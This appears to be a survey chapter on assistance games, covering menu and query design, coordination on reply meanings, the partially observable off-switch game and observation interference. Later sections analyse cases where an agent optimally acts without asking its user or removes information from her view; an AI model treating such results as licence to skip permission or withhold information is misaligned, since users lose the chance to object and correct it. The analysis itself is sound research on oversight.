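A support desk example shows why 1 − 1/e is the limit. An agent has a library of repair scripts, each of which fixes some of 100 equally likely faults. It assigns one script to each of five buttons, and the user, who knows which fault she has, presses one. The payoff is 1 if the script fixes her fault and 0 otherwise. The best menu is the five scripts that together fix the most faults.

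This is the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any such problem can be turned into an assistance game with free replies, where each element becomes a preference, each set becomes an agent action, and k is the number of replies. They then use Uriel Feige's 1998 proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which some k sets cover every element from problems in which no k sets cover more than slightly over 63% of them.

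A fast method that always earned 70% of the best payoff could distinguish the two kinds of problem, because it would cover at least 70% of the elements in the first kind, which is impossible in the second. The same reasoning applies to any fixed share above 1 − 1/e, so guaranteeing such a share is NP-hard.

Learning algorithms can use randomness, so the result for them depends on a slightly different condition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn to earn a higher share unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never gives a false "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with at least some fixed positive probability.

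The proof uses a hypothetical better learning algorithm to build a test for a coverage problem. The test runs the algorithm on random preferences derived from the problem and answers "yes" if any policy pair it produces reaches a required average payoff. If no menu covers enough, no pair can reach that payoff, so the test never gives a false "yes". If some menu covers everything, the algorithm's average payoff must be high enough that at least one pair probably reaches the requirement. Such an algorithm would therefore imply that RP equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

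The difficulty comes from choosing options that complement one another. It remains even when replies are unambiguous and carry no penalty, and every payoff is 0 or 1. But this result is about the worst case as problems grow. With 100 scripts and five buttons, there are about 75 million menus, and a computer can check them all. The limit matters more for an agent that builds its options from long sequences of actions, because it can have far too many options to list.

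### Judging a question by what follows each answer

An earlier paper on recommender systems, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010), studied a similar problem. It analysed questions that ask a user to pick her favourite from a set of products. The set can be valued as a menu, by the average payoff from the item she picks, or as a question, by the average payoff from the best item the system could recommend after learning her choice, whether or not that item was in the set.

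An offer's value as a question is never lower than its value as a menu, since the agent can always recommend the item the user picked, and it may be higher. For example, offering X or Y is worth 8 as a menu but 10 as a question, because a user who picks Y over X must want the centre, so an agent that treats her answer only as evidence will book Z.

Booking Z makes the user better off here, but it breaks the agent's promise to book what she chose. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if users answer without error, an agent that can choose its options freely loses nothing by keeping such promises. The best menu of k options is then also the best question with k options, and it is worth the same as a menu and as a question. The proof replaces each option with the item that the system would recommend if the user picked it. This turns a choice between X and Y into a choice between X and Z, and the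 new menu is always worth at least as much as the old question.

Repeating this replacement is also a practical way to find good menus. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) call this method query iteration in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*. Each user picks her favourite option, and the system then improves each option for the users who picked it. In game-theoretic terms, the two sides take turns making a best response.

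The process can stop at a poor menu. If it starts with Y and a slightly worse hotel in the same street, everyone picks Y, the system learns nothing, and the average stays at 6. A list of the items with the highest averages can also be a poor menu, because they may all suit the same people.

In their tests, though, query iteration worked well. With 506 options, it took 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.93 seconds for greedy selection, two days to search for the best menu, and two weeks to search for the best question by brute force.

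Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to questions of any form. A question with k possible answers can lead to at most k different plans, so the agent could just as well ask the user to choose among those plans. In the hotel example, asking "Are you mainly going for the beach?" earns 10, the same as offering X or Z.

This way of judging questions may not pick the question that removes the most uncertainty. Suppose the user is also equally likely to prefer a high or a low floor, and that getting the right one is worth 0.2. Asking about the floor removes as much uncertainty as asking about the location, but it raises the average by 0.1 instead of 4. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also distinguishes questions that help to find a good policy from questions that reduce uncertainty evenly. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a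 robot considers asking a person to choose between two actions and works out what it would believe after each answer, with the aim of earning a high reward with few questions.

### Plans that are too long to compare

A robot's options are usually whole plans, and even a small task can have too many to list. Zhang and colleagues prove that every plan in the best menu is the best single plan for some group of possible preferences. In the hotel example, X is best for users who want the beach, Z for users who want the centre, and Y for the two groups together. With ten possible preferences there are only 1,023 such groups, however many plans there are. They use an optimisation program to find the next option for the greedy method directly, although the program can still be slow when there are many possible preferences.

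People may also be unable to compare complete plans, since a plan specifies an action for every situation the robot might encounter. Zhang and colleagues therefore first find a good menu of plans, then look for an easier question whose answer best predicts which plan the operator would have chosen. To answer it, she looks at several short sequences of movements from the same starting point and picks the one closest to what she would do.

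They tested this on a simulated robot that collected rocks on a grid without knowing which rocks its operator wanted. With five possible preferences, the greedy menus came close to the best ones and took much less time to compute. When the operator could choose between only two sequences, the new method beat two earlier ones, which looked for the largest change in beliefs or the greatest difference between sequences. Its advantage grew when one possible preference had a much higher payoff than the others and shrank when the operator had more sequences to choose from. With ten preferences and eight answers, questions about short sequences were much less useful than questions about complete plans.

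A driving simulation showed why the choice of question matters. The operator might want to avoid other cars, hit them, or swerve at the last moment, and two of the five possible preferences also favoured a particular lane. The most useful two-way question revealed whether she wanted to hit another car. The method that looked for the greatest difference compared the leftmost path with the rightmost one, so her answer gave the robot little information about collisions. All these tests used simulated operators who never made mistakes.

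### When people choose badly from the menu

When users make errors in choosing, adding an option can make a menu worse, so monotonicity no longer holds. Suppose a user picks each hotel with probability proportional to exp(0.3u), where u is its payoff to her. Offering X and Z yields an average payoff of about 9.5. Adding Y lowers this to about 8.7, because she sometimes picks Y when a better hotel is available.

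Viappiani and Boutilier found that their main result holds fairly well when the user makes errors. If she picks each wrong option with a small fixed probability, the best menu of at most k options is still the best question of that size. If her errors follow the exponential pattern above, the best menu is nearly as good as the best question, because mistakes between nearly equal options lose little value.

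*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this result in a system that suggests how a person could change an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. The system builds its menus greedily, as if the user never made errors. The menus are still good because there is a limit on how much a user's errors can reduce their quality.

If the agent lacks reliable probabilities for what the user wants, it can choose the menu with the smallest worst-case regret. Worst-case regret is the most by which the user's outcome could fall short of her best one. It is 0 for a menu of X and Z and 4 for a menu of X and Y. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the best menu is also the best question by this standard. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use worst-case regret to choose questions for an agent that needs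 the user's explicit permission to change any feature of its surroundings.

Both approaches assume that the user has a fixed preference before she sees the menu. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) cites research in behavioural economics suggesting that people often form their preferences while deciding. A traveller with no view about location may choose differently if an agent first offers her a hotel halfway between the beach and the conference centre than if it first asks her to choose between the two.

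## Getting the human and the agent to read replies the same way

A menu only helps a user who knows what each reply leads to. If the agent hasn't told her, she and the agent need another way to agree on what each reply means. Researchers have studied two approaches, one in which each side reasons about how the other will reason and one in which both learn from many rounds of play.

### Replies with no fixed meaning

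The disk game had six equally good codes linking preferences to phrases. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example, in which a human presses a blue or a red button and a robot then picks up a blue or a red object. They can match the colours, which seems natural, or use the opposite code, which works equally well if both use it.

If the user and the agent in the disk game each pick a code at random, the agent is equally likely to delete, move or leave the videos, regardless of what the user wants. The average payoff is then about −0.67, compared with 2 when their codes match and 1 when the agent moves the videos without asking.

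Programs that learn by self-play often have this problem. In self-play, one learning process controls both players and adjusts their policies until they work well together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Two players trained together settle on a lever and always earn 1 point, but players trained separately usually settle on different levers. Strangers who choose at random earn 0.1 points on average.

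If one lever gives a reward of only 0.9, it becomes the best choice because it is the only lever both strangers can single out. Choosing at random among the other nine gives an average reward of 0.11.

Hu and colleagues built a training method called other-play on this idea. It looks for a policy that still does well when the partner's policy is relabelled at random, in any way that leaves the game unchanged. In the disk game with three blank buttons, an agent trained this way would move the videos whichever button the user pressed, which is a safe fallback but loses the whole benefit of asking.

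Real buttons usually have labels, which other-play deliberately ignores. People tend to converge on the solution that stands out, called a focal point, and Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to account for this. For typed replies, the obvious focal point is the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

A reply that also does part of the task is easier to interpret than a blank button, because it suits some goals better than others. Fisac and colleagues modeled a human who behaves pedagogically, choosing her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot interprets her actions pragmatically, assuming she chose them partly to teach it.

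They tested the approach in a simulated kitchen. In one case, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A human who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added it, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A robot that interprets her actions as if she were not trying to inform it fails to work out the recipe from the same actions.

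With four recipes and a fairly reliable human, the pragmatic approach produced the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard one. With a very erratic human, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The simulated humans behaved as the pragmatic robot assumed they would, so these results don't show how well it would work with real cooks.

The method is also slow. The value of an action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and that inference depends on the value, so the program has to solve for both together at every step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for cases where a short chain of reasoning is enough.

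In their block-building example, the human and the agent have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place. The human goes first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1, which gives these shared payoffs:

| Human's block | Agent's block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
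|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The chain of reasoning starts with a human who ignores the agent and puts her block wherever it fits. If she wants the wide shape, the block has to go at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both positions fit, so she chooses each one half the time.

Next comes a literal agent, which assumes that the human behaves this way. This is the usual assumption in inverse optimal control, a family of methods for inferring a person's goal from her behaviour. Let b be the agent's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. She is certain to place her block at the side if she does, and has a probability of one half of doing so if she doesn't. After seeing a block at the side, the agent therefore raises its probability to

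b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The formula already assumes the human never makes a mistake, so assuming she is more rational can't raise the ceiling.

The agent now expects 2/3 from placing its own block at the side and 4/3 from placing it on top, so it chooses the top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts her block on top instead, the agent becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Both replies on the agent's menu therefore lead to the tall shape, even if the human wants the wide one. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below one half.

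These two policies are also an equilibrium. The agent responds as well as it can to a human who places her blocks this way, and she can't do better by placing them differently. With b at 0.2, the two policies together average 1.6 out of a possible 2.

### How the ceiling disappears

In the third step, the human expects a literal agent and chooses her move with its response in mind. This helps only if she thinks the agent might make a mistake. If it always chose its best action, each of her moves would earn 0 when she wanted the wide shape and 2 when she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer either move.

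Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have the human imagine an agent that sometimes picks the worse action. At the noise level in most of their plots, and with b at 0.2, this agent would follow a side block with another side block about 34% of the time and a top block with another top block about 12% of the time. If she wants the wide shape, she expects about 0.68 from placing her block at the side and −0.24 from placing it on top. If she wants the tall shape, she expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top. A rational human now places her block at the side only when she wants the wide shape and on top only when she wants the tall one.

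The last step is a pragmatic agent, which expects the human to reason like this. If it assumes that she is fully rational, seeing her put a block at the side raises its probability that she wants the wide shape from 0.2 to 1. It then puts its own block at the side and completes the wide shape. If her block is on top, it also puts its own at the side, which completes the tall shape.

The pragmatic agent therefore makes the same move after either reply, and the human chooses the shape with her own block. The literal agent failed because its response cancelled out her move. Always using the side would have worked just as well, so the example is more useful for explaining the ceiling than for showing the value of interpreting replies.

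Here the reasoning moves the pair out of a poor equilibrium. Placing a block at the side and placing one on top have different consequences, and only one agent policy is optimal, so the pair doesn't have to choose between equally good codes. The same reasoning wouldn't help with blank buttons. A human who ignores the agent would press them at random, so a literal agent would learn nothing from them. A human trying to teach that agent would then have no reason to prefer any button, so a pragmatic agent would learn nothing either.

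The result also depends on how random the human thinks the agent's choices are. If she thinks the agent is ten times as rational as in the calculation above, the difference between her two moves shrinks to about 0.0025, and only an extraordinarily careful person would act on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, her rationality has to grow exponentially with the rationality she attributes to the agent. When she wants the tall shape, the difference also nearly vanishes if she thinks the agent acts almost at random.

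### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four steps lead to an optimal policy pair if two conditions hold. The first is that the teaching human's best replies for different goals never overlap, so each of these replies identifies a single goal. The second is that after she signals the goal with any of these replies, the pair can still earn as much as if the agent had known the goal from the start. They call a game that meets both conditions action-separable.

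Once the agent sees such a reply, it knows the goal and can earn the full payoff. No pair of policies can do better than one in which the agent knows the goal from the start, so this pair is optimal.

The block example meets both conditions, but the paperclip example meets neither. The human has only three possible replies for infinitely many values of θ, so different values must share a reply. And when θ is 0.49, making one of each item lowers her immediate reward by 0.02.

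Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions directly:

1. For each possible human action, it calculates what a literal agent would believe and how a noisy version of that agent would respond.
2. For each goal, it lists the actions that a teaching human would then consider best.
3. It reports failure if an action appears under two goals, or if an action falls short of the payoff the pair could earn with the goal known.
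4. Otherwise, it returns the list. The agent looks up the human's action, reads off her goal and acts on it.

The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of agent actions. With ten of each, the algorithm takes roughly 1,000 steps, while there are 10²⁰ policy pairs. It also needs the value of each pair of actions under each known goal, and computing those values is an ordinary planning problem.

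This speed is consistent with the hardness results for choosing a menu. A support desk with 100 faults and five buttons would fail the test at once, because it has fewer buttons than faults. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such cases, where one reply can only narrow down the possible goals, to future work.

The only test of the algorithm used the simulated block task, with two goals and various starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. The pragmatic agent came close to certainty in cases where the literal agent's confidence reached its limit. This confirms the calculations, but no real people took part. The test also excluded moves that fit neither shape, such as a block placed far from the others.

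### If the human is not teaching

A pragmatic agent may draw the wrong conclusion from a person who isn't thinking about the agent at all. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that in any game with a shared payoff, treating someone who is not teaching as a teacher is at least as bad as treating a teacher as someone who is not teaching.

The proof compares four pairings of human and agent. A pragmatic agent is a best response to a teaching human, so it does at least as well with her as a literal agent does. A teaching human has adapted to the literal agent, so she does at least as well with it as a human who isn't teaching. A literal agent is a best response to a human who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with her as a pragmatic agent does. The pairing of a pragmatic agent with a human who isn't teaching therefore does no better than any of the other three.

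The block example gives the following average payoffs when b is 0.2.

| | Literal agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human who ignores the agent | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human who teaches | 1.6 | 2 |

The figure of 1.2 comes from people who want the tall shape. Half the time they put their block at the side without thinking, and the pragmatic agent then completes the wide shape. When b is 0.2, the pragmatic agent does better on average only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape are teaching. When b is 0.01, about 98% of them would have to be teaching.

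Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per step. Some participants were only trying to score points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

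A simulated robot guessed from each route which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. It did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

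One reason is that people teach in different ways, or not at all. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. It was still more accurate than the literal robot, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

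Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the participants' behaviour much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do given their goals, yet worse at inferring their goals from what they do. For example, it may predict an ambiguous action equally well for two goals, which doesn't help the robot choose between them.

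Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if the agent's model of the human is wrong, pragmatic reasoning makes the agent more responsive to her actions and so gives her more control. The block example supports them. With b at 0.2, a person who wants the wide shape always gets it from the pragmatic agent and never from the literal one. Someone who gets the wide shape by accident can put her block on top next time. But she has to notice what went wrong, and greater control doesn't guarantee a higher average payoff. Their reply therefore answers a different objection from the one Milli and Dragan raised. The grid experiment also leaves the question open for agents that act after each reply, because it measured only the accuracy of guesses from recorded routes.

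Some newer evidence suggests that people look for intent in an AI partner's messages. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand, and the team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. For every card played, the researchers calculated the probability that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and compared this with the actual failure rate.

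Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the calculation predicted, and people with AI partners failed 16.4 points less often. For pairs of simple rule-based agents, the difference was −0.6 points. People took similar literal risks with each of three AI partners. However, they failed on 34.4% of plays with the partner that did not reason about intent, and on as few as 14.4% with one that did.

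This shows that the partners' hints carried more than their literal content. It doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, since a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards would have a similar effect. Two participants also made 53% of the human plays with AI partners. In those plays the human interpreted the agent's hints, so they are weak evidence of whether people choose their own messages in order to teach. The games between humans came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so many of those players may have learned the conventions beforehand.

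### Learning a code through repetition

Players who can't work out each other's code may still learn it from experience. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study T rounds of their one-reply game between a human and an agent. After each round, the agent sees the payoff but not the preference behind it, so it doesn't learn how well another action would have done.

Assistance regret measures how far the total payoff of the human and the agent falls short of a benchmark based on the best fixed policy pair in hindsight. Since no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of that pair's payoff, the benchmark is set at this fraction of it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings in the original hotel example, with payoffs divided by ten so that they lie between 0 and 1. The best policy pair earns 1,000, so the benchmark is about 632. If the human and the agent earned 600, their regret would be about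 32.

The user and the agent struggle to learn at the same time because each must adapt to the other's changing behavior. If the user changed what she meant by "go ahead" every evening, whatever the agent had learned about the phrase would be out of date by morning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore have the human change her policy rarely and the agent adapt quickly.

The human follows an algorithm that uses past preferences to choose a full policy for each player in every round, and she plays her half. The agent runs a separate learning process for each reply to learn which action works best after it, and can switch when the best action changes.

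The two main parts of their regret are then the planning algorithm's regret and the agent's losses while it adapts to changes in the human's policy. Ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions, the first part grows as √T. The second grows as √(Tp), where p is the number of stretches of play in which the human's policy is stable. The human changes policy about √T times, so p is also about √T, and the second part grows as T^(3/4). This is faster than √T, so it sets the overall rate.

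Because total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving that average takes 16 times as many rounds if total regret grows as T^(3/4), but only four times as many if it grows as T^(1/2).

To reach the faster rate, the human has to tell the agent about each change rather than let the agent discover it. Before play starts, the two agree on a code that translates sequences of replies into agent policies, and on a random string of replies that means "a new policy follows". With three possible replies, three actions and 10,000 rounds, the string is 17 replies long, which keeps the probability of its appearing by accident in normal play to at most 1 in 10,000. Three more replies are enough to specify any of the 27 policies. During those 20 rounds, her replies don't reflect what she currently wants.

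No algorithm can achieve regret below T^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. But the faster method assumes that the two sides already share a code, which is much of what they were supposed to learn. With a typed interface, the user could establish a code by writing "from now on, 'go ahead' means delete", provided that the agent understands the sentence. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the faster rate is possible without such an agreement, and how regret has to grow with the number of replies and actions.

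These guarantees are about the long run. If all the hidden constants were 1, then with three replies and three actions the guarantee would be meaningless for more than a billion rounds with the slower method and for millions of rounds with the faster one. Learning could be much faster in practice, because the guarantees cover the worst case, but the paper has no experiments that measure its speed.

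Few users would follow the human's algorithm, either, and a more realistic user might keep using the same code. In the disk game, any fixed one-to-one code is half of an optimal pair, so the agent only has to learn the other half, and its regret grows as √T without any prearranged signals. But if she types "go ahead" to everything, the agent will learn only to move the videos. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier research on how codes emerge also offers no guarantee that learners will reach the best equilibrium.

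The guarantees allow the user's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the agent does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent can choose each preference after studying the earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose there are three preferences and two replies, and the user and agent earn 1 when the agent identifies the preference. In hindsight, the best fixed pair of policies earns at least 2/3 per round. But the user and the agent choose their current policies independently, so the opponent can always find a preference that the agent will identify at most half the time. They fall short of the best fixed pair by at least 1/6 per round, however long they play. A real user has no reason to change her mind in the most damaging way, but if the agent influences what she wants, the guarantees no longer apply. They also don't cover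 games in which the agent has private information.

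## Proposing when each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows, plus her own preferences. Real agents often know things their users don't. A coding agent may have read every line of the script it proposes to run, while the user approving it may have seen only its name. The user may also know things about her computer that the agent can't see. Garber and colleagues designed the partially observable off-switch game to study whether an agent should still defer to the human in such cases.

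### The File Deletion game

The game starts with a random state of the world, and the human and the agent each observe part of it. They then have the same moves as in the original game, and their shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The game lasts one round, replying does not reduce the payoff, both players are rational, and both know the rules and the prior. These conditions were enough to make waiting optimal in the original game, and the only change is that the agent may now have private information.

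In the main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing earns 0, and running the code earns the following payoffs.

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
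| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files.

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. With version 1.0, she expects an average of −1 from letting the code run, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she expects an average of 2, so she agrees. The code then runs only on version 2.0, for an overall average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

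In the only optimal policy pair, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The code now runs in every case except the one where it would crash the computer, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

Asking about legacy code would lower the payoff because the user would always give the wrong answer. She would refuse the code on version 1.0, where it earns 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Her answers are rational given that she can't tell which code the agent has, and she and the agent want the same thing. But her refusal no longer shows that the action is bad, which the original theorem requires.

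If the agent could tell her which code it had, they would run it only when it was compatible and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The agent could then wait for her permission every time without losing anything. A designer who requires the agent to ask before running any code therefore gives up 3/4 only if the agent can't explain its request.

The optimal pair earns more than constant asking, but Garber and colleagues still worry about the requests it omits, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. Maximising it can then lead to actions she would object to, and an agent that acts without asking her gives her no chance to object.

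### When one side can be left to decide

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the other player has already observed. For example, the agent's observations are redundant if it has only an unreliable log of the user's version number and the user knows the true number. Formally, the agent's observation is independent of the state given the user's observation.

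If the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always waits. If the human's are redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits. In both cases, the better-informed side can decide alone, even if neither side knows the full state.

The proof of the first half starts with an agent that sees an exact copy of everything the human sees. This agent knows nothing that she doesn't, so it can leave every decision to her without loss. Replacing the copy with the agent's real, noisier observations can't raise the best possible payoff. A pair in which the agent always waits earns the same as before, because the agent wasn't using its observations, so that pair is still optimal.

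In the original off-switch game, the agent's observations are redundant, but the human's are not, because only she knows her preferences. An agent could safely stop asking on grounds of redundancy only if it already knew whatever mattered about those preferences. In the File Deletion game, neither side's observations are redundant, so we can't use the result to determine who should decide.

### More information can mean fewer requests

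Garber and colleagues show that giving a human more information can make an agent defer to her less often, even though the agent can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. They show this with a second version of the game, which has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
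| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worse on average than not running it, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The agent's best policy is to ask every time, and the pair earns 1.

If she can see the full number, the best pair earns 4/3. The agent now runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and allows on the other two. If it also asked about code A, her answers would block that code on version 1.0, where it helps, and allow it on version 1.1, where it does harm. If the agent asked every time, the pair could earn at most 7/6.

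Making the agent less informed can also reduce deference. In another example, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a user's program but might add new ones. The user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The agent knows roughly how many bugs there are.

| User | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

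If the agent can distinguish all three cases, it asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When asked, novices say yes and experts say no, so the fix happens exactly when it helps, and the average payoff is 11/6. If the agent can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Otherwise it goes ahead, because that is better on average than letting experts refuse, although it sometimes leaves an expert worse off by 1. The average payoff falls to 5/3, and the agent asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

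In both examples, the human and the agent are choosing a set of states in which the action will happen, and what they can observe limits which sets they can achieve. When the user can see only the first digit of her version number, no pair of policies runs the code in every case except the one that loses 5. When she can see the full number, such a pair exists, and it requires the agent to run code A without asking. New information lets the two coordinate on a better plan, which may involve more or less waiting.

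The payoff of the best pair of policies can't fall, though, because the players can ignore any new information and act as before. Garber and colleagues take this result from earlier work in game theory. Here, one set of observations is more informative than another if adding noise to the first would produce the second. The noise in each player's observation must not depend on what the other player has seen, because it could then pass information between them.

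### Limited messages

Garber and colleagues let the two players exchange free messages after making their observations and before acting. Allowing more messages never lowers the best payoff. If the agent can report everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits, and if the human can report everything she has seen, there is one in which the agent never waits.

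In the File Deletion game, the agent can tell the user which code it has and let her decide, or she can tell the agent her version number and let it decide. Both options earn a payoff of 2, so a designer who looks only at the payoff has no reason to prefer either, but only the first gives the user the final say.

The results are less clear-cut when there are too few messages to report everything. The table below adapts an example from Garber and colleagues, with slightly different payoffs because the original example doesn't quite prove their point. With the original payoffs, an agent with two messages could always wait and still reach the best payoff. In the example, an agent has one of three patches, the user has one of four machines, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

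| User's machine | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| X | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Y | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without messages, the agent should always ask. The user agrees only if she has machine Z, where every patch works, and the average is 5.

If the agent has two labels to attach to its requests, it should use them to tell patch 1 from patch 2, since confusing those two greatly reduces what the pair earns, and install patch 3 without asking. The pair then earns about 6.6. If the agent also asked about patch 3, it would have to reuse a label, and the pair could earn at most 6.5. With a third label, the agent can identify every patch and go back to asking each time, which earns about 6.9.

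As the number of labels grows, the agent goes from asking every time to asking less often, and back to asking every time. In this version, it still asks in two thirds of cases when it has two labels. But Garber and colleagues' construction allows patches 1 and 2 to be as rare as we like, provided that more is at stake when they occur, so the agent may hardly ever ask.

Letting the user send fewer messages can also make the agent ask less. In another example, the agent asks in 40% of cases when the user can first send it one of two messages, but in only 20% when she can send none. Without her message, it can't tell when some of the smaller benefits are worth pursuing, so it switches itself off instead of asking.

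### Explaining the evidence as well as the policy

A user can know what the agent will do after each reply and still not know enough to choose. In the File Deletion game, the agent might write, "If you say yes, I'll run this code, and if you say no, I won't." This message states the whole contingent policy, but it doesn't help a user with version 1.0 decide what to say. If the agent adds that the code works only on version 2.0, she can answer correctly.

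The agent could also say, "Tell me your version number, and I'll run the code only if it's compatible." This also earns 2, and the user doesn't have to judge the code, but she has to rely on the agent's reading of it. If the agent instead states what it found, a user who knows better can object.

A request can sometimes convey the agent's evidence without an explanation. In the optimal File Deletion pair, the agent asks only when it has modern code, so a user who knows this policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the human doesn't make this kind of inference.

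In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot has inspected the shelf, but the operator has not. She puts the probability of damage at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the action. Before she knows whether the robot will ask, she has to decide whether to step in if it does. If she ignores what she could infer from a request, she plans to let the robot carry on.

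Suppose the robot finds that the shelf is damaged. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot expects the human to allow the action anyway, so it goes ahead without asking, and the expected loss is 840. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she would plan to stop the action, and the loss would be 100.

The robot is also unsure what the operator values. Asking about a damaged shelf is worthwhile if the probability that she would want to stop the action is above about 12%. If it is 50%, the shared understanding raises the average payoff across sound and damaged shelves by 96.

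The operator in this example knows what each of her replies would do, but not why the robot would ask. She would also learn nothing about the shelf from a request if the robot asked about sound shelves as often as damaged ones. An agent that asks about everything therefore has to say what is unusual about a particular request.

The most useful evidence is sometimes a single relevant fact rather than a full list of what the agent has seen. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the human and the agent each see one of two numbers, both of which are 1 or 2. Acting earns 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Without communication, they can earn at most 3/4 on average. If the human instead learns only whether the numbers differ, and the agent sees nothing, they earn 1 on average, even though she no longer knows either number, because the payoff depends only on whether they differ.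 Similarly, in the File Deletion game, a message saying that the code is compatible with the user's system would be enough, provided that something had checked the code against her version.

### When a helpful agent would hide information

An agent's proposal also affects what the human sees before she replies. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an agent that shares her payoff would ever have a reason to keep information from her. They define observation interference as taking an action when another would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative signal.

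In the main example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running programs on graphics processors. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the agent knows which. The agent can remove entries from the list but can't send a message. The user then picks a version and receives a reward of 1 if it is compatible. If the list has four versions and one is compatible, she has a 25% chance of picking it. If the agent removes the other three, she is certain to pick it.

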